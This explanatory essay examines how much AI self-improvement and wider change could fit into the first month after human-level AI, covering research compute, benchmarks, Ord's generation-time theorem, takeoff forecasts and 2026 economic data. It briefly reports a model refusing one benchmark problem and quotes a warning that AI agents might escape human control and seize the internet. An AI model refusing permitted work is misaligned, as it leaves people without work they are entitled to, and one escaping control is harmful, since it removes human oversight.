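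The data cannot show which estimate is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on computing for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same elasticities. But if the ratio changed a lot over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on experiments near the size of the leading models could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

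Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could check each design for errors before running it, stop failing experiments early, and concentrate on prompts and tools, which take little computing power to test. Eth and Davidson concede that if experiments are informative only on models close to the best available, they will need more computing power as the models improve.

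More direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests AI models on designing experiments with a fixed amount of computing power. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to think for longer while its experiments were running, it got about 1.38 times as much out of the same computing power, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. *TasteVal* also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. Thinking can therefore replace some experiments, at least in small projects that run on a single chip.

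### How good is AI at AI research?

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well models design experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. They set eight problems in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a coding agent carried it out on a single graphics processor and reported back. Every run used the same coding agent and had 40 hours of processor time.

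Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically have needed about 17 hours where the best expert needed 40. Each of its runs cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but its advantage was almost the same on the other seven alone.

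The efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models therefore reach a given result much sooner, while their best results are improving no faster than before. Reaching known results sooner frees chips for other work, but a company at the frontier also needs results that nobody has reached.

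None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for originality contained a newly invented component. The best ones combined or modified published methods. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so this may reflect what anyone can invent in 40 hours of processor time more than the limits of AI.

Some weaknesses were specific to the models. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was worse at telling real progress from luck. The problems came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores, and four problems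 are too few to be sure of the drop.

TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers agree with each other 77% of the time.

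### How far is this from full automation?

Evidence from inside the AI companies shows large gains in programming and smaller gains in overall progress. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity when it released Claude Mythos Preview. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded, according to Globaia's summary, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, on tasks with clear goals, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The figures cover different periods, but the pattern matches what Amdahl's formula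 predicts when AI speeds up only part of the work.

METR also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI does a growing share of the company's AI development but cannot yet design and build its own successor without people.

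Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Reported gains since companies began using coding agents suggest about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, so progress would slow without more chips or people. The estimate is rough, and the 9% appears to be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

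Automating the last human tasks could make a large difference. Jaffe and Sherburn added TasteVal's recent trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model and assumed that AI directed every experiment, with no research money going to people. Under those assumptions, progress sustained itself over most of the plausible range for γ, which measures how much a more capable AI researcher adds compared with extra copies. When a third of the money still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Rough estimates for 2024 are close to this unfavourable case, with salaries making up about a third of the cost of developing a model and experiments using most of the computing power.

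Partial automation could also produce only a brief spurt of progress. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve rapidly at tasks a computer can score, including the design of better algorithms, without improving as much at other tasks. A human-level AI could then greatly speed up AI research while becoming little better at deciding which theory of gravity to believe.

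## How much self-improvement fits into one month?

A company has to train each improved model before that model can help design the next one. If a round of training takes three months, a human-level AI finished on 1 March will have no successor of its own design by 31 March, however good its ideas are. Anything it contributes to physics that month will come from the abilities it started with.

Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. He thinks forecasters have neglected it, because the equations they usually use leave it out.

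### Rounds and smooth curves

In Jones's smooth growth equation, every gain helps with further research immediately. Ord compares the real process to a microphone near a loudspeaker. Sound from the speaker enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve describes these steps well because they are so short, but a step in AI may last for months.

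He therefore treats growth as a series of rounds. If A(n) is the system's ability after n rounds, and f is the gain from one more round, then

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n)).

No finite number of rounds can make A infinite, because each round adds only a finite amount. If a system starts with an ability of 2 and squares it every round, its ability grows to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion, all of which are finite. To reach infinity by a particular date, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to keep getting shorter.

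The rounds would also have to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a month. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a month, and so on, would fit because they add up to exactly one month. Rounds of one month, a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. More than 91,000 of them would fit into a year, but infinitely many would not fit into any finite time.

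Ord's theorem is that ability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A system must meet both conditions to reach infinity, however well it does on one of them. A system whose gains fell from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on could still get there if its rounds shrank fast enough. A system that squared its ability every week never would, because its rounds would not get any shorter.

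Smooth equations can therefore make an infinite explosion look easier to reach than it is. But the theorem does not rule out enormous growth, as the squaring example shows. A one-month forecast depends on how many rounds of self-improvement fit into the month and how much each round adds.

### Four rounds or none

The table gives some examples for a 30-day month. The system starts with an ability of 1, and unfinished rounds do not count.

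| Length of a round | Gain per round | Rounds finished in 30 days | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Doubles | 0 | 1 |
| 30 days | Doubles | 1 | 2 |
| 7 days | Doubles | 4 | 16 |
| 1 day | 10% | 30 | 17 |
| 1 day | 1% | 30 | 1.3 |
| 10 days, then each 10% shorter than the last | Doubles | 3 | 8 |
| 15 days, then each half as long, but never under a day | Doubles | 5 | 32 |

Daily improvements of 10% achieve about as much as four weekly doublings. In the sixth row, the rounds meet the Zeno condition, and the system would reach infinity on day 100. But it finishes only three rounds in the first month, the same number as if every round took ten days.

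The last row shows the effect of a minimum round length. A one-day minimum reduces the number of rounds that fit into the 30 days from infinitely many to five, and the result from "infinite" to 32.

Ord thinks it very likely that there is some minimum length for each round. In that case, growth would speed up while AI was shortening the rounds, then become exponential at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as the system approached some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup from AI would bring a decade of progress every year.

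The meaning of "doubles" in the table depends on what A measures. Doubling efficiency has a clear meaning, but intelligence has no agreed unit. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but Ord points out that the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. So a factor of 16 does not mean that the AI is sixteen times as intelligent.

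### A singularity with a slow first month

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of an explosion, which Ord describes. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years, and Solomonoff supposed that AI took over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model.

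A smooth curve through these doublings has the formula

speed after t years = 4 / (4 − t).

The formula gives 2 after two years and 4 after three, as it should. After one month it gives 48/47, a gain of about 2%. If the gains come in steps instead, the first month adds nothing, because the first new computer is still 23 months away.

In the month that begins two months before the end, by contrast, speed doubles from 24 times its starting value to 48 times. A forecast for the "first month" therefore depends on where along the curve the human-level AI appears. It would probably not appear at the very beginning, because less capable AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026.

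Solomonoff's model also has gaps. Ord notes that faster chips have needed more and more researchers and money, and that a factory needs time to produce each new generation. Software has fewer of these delays, so rounds of software improvement should be shorter.

### How long did a round take in 2026?

AI companies run several self-improvement loops, and Ord gives their lengths only as orders of magnitude. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Designing a better version of pretraining, a model's main training, takes months. Redesigning the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can take seconds.

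OpenAI's published dates narrow this down a little. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, and by 1 August the company had used an early version to solve ten mathematical problems. If the main training began after the cutoff, OpenAI had a usable model within about three months. The public release followed on 3 September, but a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it.

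Training that starts from an existing model can be much quicker. AlphaProof's practice on formal problems took the equivalent of 20 days on 4,000 chips. The model that proved the Navier–Stokes result did so only eight days into training, so its training probably started from an earlier model.

| What changes | Rough length of a round | Rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Decades | 0 |
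| Pretraining | Months | 0 |
| Later training | Days to weeks | 1 to 4 |
| Scaffold | Seconds to hours | Hundreds or more |

These lengths are estimates, and the one for later training is based on very few examples. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks that a computer can score.

Scaffold rewriting is the quickest loop, but it probably also runs out of improvements first. An agent could rewrite its scaffold a thousand times in an afternoon, but Ord doubts that this would take it far while the model inside stayed the same. The first few rewrites would probably help, and after that the model itself would have to improve. Later training is the most promising route to a successor within the month, because it changes the model and can finish in time.

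Experiments take time too. For their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a typical month at a leading company in which one big training run uses most of the computing power. The research teams share the rest, and each completes one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. The best ideas then go into the big run. At that pace, a team would learn from only four small runs in a month, even if its AI researchers thought of the next experiment instantly.

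Better software could shorten the rounds. If a new method halves the computation needed for training, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or a better one in the same time. Cutting a 90-day run to a week would require roughly a 13-fold gain in efficiency, and if the company used the whole gain for speed, the new model would be no better than the old one.

A company also doesn't have to wait for a training run to end. It can save a copy of the model partway through, called a checkpoint, and use it while training continues. The November 2026 proposal *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would make companies test each checkpoint for a fixed period before using it internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Companies could keep training the checkpoint in the meantime. With checkpoints in use, the staircase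 has many small steps, so the smooth curve approximates it better.

### A six-week delay that costs three days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, which provided an unusual test of how much one round matters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

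If a human-level AI had appeared at the start of the six-week delay, its first month would have ended before the company began pretraining a successor.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, nevertheless estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers this slightly too low. The estimate is small because the company's research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

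Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a similar rule that allows AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old. In Ord's terms, such rules lengthen the generation time by law.

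In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate how waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 60-day wait for every new AI model delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If each AI model could be designed only by the one just before it, ten rounds with a 60-day wait would add 600 days. In the simulation, the 60-day wait caused a delay only about twice its length because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

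This weakens the argument from generation time, at least while each model improves only modestly on the last, because an AI that missed one round would lose little. The argument is stronger when a successor would be far better than its predecessor, since the older model is then a poor substitute. A single extra round within the month would also matter most in that case.

The estimates in days look more precise than they are. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model and offers an alternative with eight. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon gets easier, could move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

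### How much progress in the first month?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the overall speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, without modelling separate rounds in their main simulation. The simulation starts when a company fully automates its AI research. For every human researcher, the company has 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so together they do 900 times as much thinking as the human researchers. The simulation assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

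One estimate is that software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. This draws partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much such automation would speed up overall AI progress, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, averaging about 5. Their answers to separate questions about each source of speed-up implied about 14 times.

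Davidson and Houlden assume that half of past AI progress came from software and half from extra computing power. With no new chips, eight months' worth of software progress therefore equals four months of ordinary AI progress. The results below assume that the initial speed-up stays constant for a month.

| Initial speed-up in software | Software progress in the first month | Equivalent in overall AI progress |
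|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 months' worth | 1 month |
| 8 times (median) | 8 months' worth | 4 months |
| 32 times | 32 months' worth | 16 months |

At the low end, a company with fully automated research would progress no faster than before, because the better software would only make up for the missing chips. At the high end, it would make dramatic progress within the month.

The speed can also change after the first month. Their simulations give these chances of a large jump:

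| Amount of ordinary AI progress | Within four months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 40% | About 60% |
| At least 10 years | About 10% | About 20% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. To fit that much progress into four months, software would have to improve on average 18 times as fast as before. Only about a fifth of the simulations start at that speed or faster, so progress must have accelerated along the way in at least about half of those that fit three years of progress into four months. In those cases, the first month would be slower than the four-month average.

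Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also ran a version in which part of the software progress goes into shortening training runs, and reached the same broad conclusion. Over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, but they think thirty times as fast would require a major new approach to AI.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

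Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast is more aggressive. It starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human coder but much faster and more cheaply. The next stages are a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace the best human researcher, and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any person at AI research.

For each gap, they guessed how long people with the same chips would need to cross it without AI, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. The last column of the table compares one month of work at each milestone's speed with the gap to the next milestone.

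| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up from AI | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Share of the gap covered in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years | 10% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years | 11% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years | 22% |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – | – |

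The speed-up grows between milestones, so a company would cover more than these shares in later months. Even so, no stage fits into a single month in the median forecast, which is four months from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and nine months to superintelligence at every mental task.

The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence running from June 2027 to beyond 2100. It also includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the first gap would take no time.

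The group has revised its forecast several times since. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the predicted date for full automation of coding by three to five years. It also gave more weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In some simulations the explosion took months, and in others it stalled until more chips arrived. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three. The earlier 2025 forecast had put the median for a similar transition at about one year, so the revised takeoff was slower as well as later.

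Then the dates moved earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

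The November revision was larger and followed METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Most of the change is in when they expect takeoff to start, which has little bearing on how much self-improvement fits into its first month.

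### Starting from an average adult

These forecasts begin with AI that has already automated AI research, or at least all the programming involved. An AI that only matched an average adult would have to learn the field first.

Suppose AI research takes as long to learn as mathematics, and an AI learns as efficiently as a student but at 50 times human speed. It would complete the equivalent of a first degree and a doctorate in 16 days, leaving 14 days for two weekly rounds of self-improvement. If each round doubled its ability, it would end the month 4 times as capable as when it finished its studies. An AI that started with expert ability could complete four rounds and become 16 times as capable. If each round took three months, neither AI would have a successor by the end of the month.

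## Would a month of discoveries change the world outside research?

A nurse or a bus driver won't notice an AI's first month of results until other people put them to use. Somebody has to understand a result and find a use for it. Engineers have to turn it into something that works, test it, and in some industries get a regulator's approval. Then companies have to build it in quantity, and customers have to change their habits. A fast AI could do much of the thinking in these steps, but thinking may take only a small part of the time.

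### From a theorem to a hospital

In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that if you know the total of some quantity along every straight line through an object, you can work out the quantity at each point inside. An X-ray beam measures such a total, because how much it weakens depends on all the tissue it passes through. With X-rays from enough angles, we can therefore compute an image of a slice through someone's head. The physicist Allan Cormack, who didn't know about Radon's proof, worked out the mathematics again and published it in 1963. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, then built the first CT scanner for patients.

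Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a much faster case. It contains mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop the immune system from attacking mRNA.

| Step | CT scanner | Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 46 years, from Radon's theorem to Cormack's paper | 15 years, from the 2005 paper to the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 |
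| Engineering | About 4 years | 2 days for the design, then 2 months to make and check the first doses |
| Testing | About 6 months, from the first patient to the public announcement | 8 months, from the first volunteer to the main results |
| Approval | Not required in the United States until 1976 | 1 month |
| Building | About a year until an American hospital had one | Began during testing |
| Adoption | Several more years before the United States had a thousand | Most of a year before half the world's people had had a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine |

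An AI that designed Moderna's Covid vaccine in one second would have saved only two days. The rest of the eleven months between the genome's release and the vaccine's approval went mostly on manufacturing and waiting. Moderna could not tell whether the vaccine worked until enough of its 30,000 volunteers had caught the virus in daily life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions that American regulators did not hold their key meeting on the similar Pfizer vaccine until almost a month after its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

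The CT scanner is a more encouraging example for an AI that can read quickly. An AI that knew every mathematical journal and every problem in medicine might have connected Radon's 1917 theorem with X-rays within minutes. That would not have produced a scanner at the time, because nobody had a computer to reconstruct the images. Computers now exist, so an AI's quickest practical successes may come from old results whose uses nobody has noticed. For an invention like the scanner, the AI would still have to get a machine built and tested on patients.

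### Ten months of progress in one

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. Their model is a version of Jones's growth equation, applied to the whole economy instead of AI software. In the long run, it gives

growth in technology = λ × growth in research effort ÷ β,

where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

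Ten times as much progress requires research effort to grow by 40% a year. Effort also has to jump about 21-fold at the start, because technology would otherwise take years to reach the new pace. Over ten years, effort would have to grow about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow much faster. They estimate that after matching human effort, it would grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, even if companies could no longer enlarge their training runs and AI did not speed up its own development.

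One objection is that research also needs laboratories and experiments. The forecasters reply that progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise the average pace even if drug development and particle physics lagged behind. They also expect AI to choose experiments much more carefully and learn more from existing data. If they assume that thinking makes up 70% of research and hold everything physical fixed, the initial jump has to be nearly four times as big, which is still well within their forecast.

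In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable case, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology improve by about 20% a year, around 13 times the usual rate. This estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that once they include it, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

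If AI did compress a century of progress into a decade, that would be ten times the normal pace, so one month would bring ten months of ordinary progress. That usually means slightly better batteries, a few new drugs and some software updates. The first month might bring even less, because MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort leads to new technology. In their historical example, physicists working at ten times the actual speed would still have taken around 200 days to go from discovering nuclear fission to testing a bomb.

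They expect an "industrial explosion" later, once robots can build factories that build more robots. New power plants and advanced factories currently take one to three years to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months, which they treat as the fast extreme. In one of their examples, automated factories grow by 75% every two years, which is far faster than today's economy grows but only a little over 2% a month.

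Dario Amodei forecasts a similar pace for biology and medicine, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). That is again about ten months' progress in a month. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejects two extremes: that a superhuman AI would transform the world instantly, and that it would add very little because data or society holds everything back. He borrows an idea from economics to ask how much extra intelligence adds when other things stay fixed. A second worker on a small farm adds a lot to the harvest, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing because the land is the same size.

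Amodei's list of those other things includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Even a very clever biologist, for example, has to wait for cells to divide. Amodei thinks that an AI would gradually find ways round many of these limits, for example by inventing an experiment that needs fewer animals or takes less time. The limits would therefore matter most in the first month, when the AI has had hardly any time to get round them.

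### Know-how, habits and slow tasks

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also thinks intelligence is no longer the scarce ingredient, but he goes further. He expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, because few fields require as much brainpower as the Riemann hypothesis. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang wrote on 22 November, soon after the announcement of the Riemann proof, that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" are all that still keep AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. By plumbing he presumably means the connections that let a model use a company's files, tools and machines.

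Wang's account of the past two years gives some idea of how long the gaps take to close. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 could solve the hardest questions in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Wang says these questions demand more intellectual ability than most engineers use at work. But developers still needed much of the next two years to give models the know-how and practical skills for coding and cybersecurity, fields where an experiment may take only minutes.

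Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as saying that many physicists would call the bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He may well be right about the physics, but Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. More than 80% went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium, and a cleverer physicist would still have needed those plants.

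At the other end of the range, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to arrive "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and that a long chain of events separates development from deployment. They say this would hold even if AI began improving itself. On their view, a month of dramatic progress inside a company would change little outside it.

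Adoption is slow partly because trying a tool is much easier than reorganising work around it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of hours. The estimate predates the agents of 2026, so the share of hours is probably much higher now.

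His main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories did not get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and left the shafts and belts in place. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building to suit the work. They also had to retrain people and wait until the old equipment wore out.

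Adoption has been faster than that in software. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, so a profession that works entirely on computers can change its habits within two years, though that is still much longer than a month. Programming may be unusual, since programmers can try a new tool the day it appears and usually find out at once whether the code runs.

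In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti explain why growth might stay modest even after AI has taken over most tasks. They treat an economy as a chain of tasks that people cannot easily swap for one another, so the slow tasks hold back the rest. Machines now do arithmetic billions of times more cheaply than clerks once did, but the economy has not grown a billionfold, because people also want houses, haircuts and nursing. As a task gets cheaper, it takes up a smaller share of spending, so further cuts in its cost add less and less to growth.

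Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth, but gradually, over decades. The main reply is that AI and robots may eventually do the slow tasks as well, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. That disagreement matters a great deal for 2050 but hardly affects a forecast for one month, because nobody could build enough robots in that time to replace the nurses and builders.

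### The thirty days after 3 September

OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era on 3 September 2026, which gave forecasters a rough way to test their predictions. The first thirty days ended on 2 October.

Mathematics changed the most. Within a week, OpenAI's models had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and shown that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. The company's 722 manuscripts came just four days after the thirty-day period ended.

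The mood also changed quickly. According to The Hornet, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in the first week over the race to build self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and stayed, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Amodei said large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps in as little as six months. The newsletter's author does not think the risk is existential yet, but bought tinned food and a torch with a built-in radio, mostly in case of a power cut.

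Most people's work stayed the same, although Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra could lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return or book a tennis court. According to Business Standard, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was much faster but still failed about a quarter of the tasks, so a company that used it to process invoices would have had to check its work for errors.

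Governments responded within the month, but with voluntary measures. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that, on the day of the launch, the American review that OpenAI's president cited was voluntary and did not amount to clearance, while Europe had no check before release. On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, about four months after the declaration.

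Official statistics give a wider view.

| Measure | Latest figure covering September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US jobs added | 29,000 in September | 45,000 a month on average over the previous year |
| US unemployment rate | 4.2% in September | 4.1% in August |
| US job openings | 7.52 million in September | 7.19 million in August |
| US output (GDP), annual rate of growth | 4.3% in the third quarter | 2.2% in the second quarter |
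| US output per hour, change over a year | 2.1% in the third quarter | 2.2% in the second quarter |

September's weak hiring does not necessarily show that AGI is destroying jobs. CBS News' *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts* (2026) links it to energy prices and inflation, and cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which layoffs fell to their lowest level in four years. Employment changed little in most large industries. The government also lowered its figures for July and August by a total of 60,000 jobs, about twice the number that employers added in September, according to Financial Express' *US jobs report*.

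The survey's timing makes it an even weaker test. American employers report how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the September count covered at most the first ten days of the AGI era. Job openings are a more useful figure because the government counts them on the last business day of the month. They rose by 333,000, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics still described as a small change, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

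### What the growth figures contain

The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) gives the growth in the quarter itself as 1.1%. The 4.3% is an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) calls it the fastest pace in three years. The first estimate was 3.4%, and much of the upward revision to investment came from new data on software prices. The government will publish another estimate on 23 December.

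The same quarter of 2025 is a useful comparison because nobody at OpenAI had declared AGI by then. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated growth in that quarter at 4.3% too. Later revisions must have lowered that estimate, because otherwise the 2026 quarter could not have been the fastest since 2023.

AI contributed to the growth of 2026, mainly because companies spent so much on it. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to the first estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Some of that spending does not raise American output, because the chips come from abroad. Zahn's *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* explains that the government subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. Companies must also have planned and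 ordered most of this equipment long before September, so the investment reflects what they expected AI to do much more than what it did that month.

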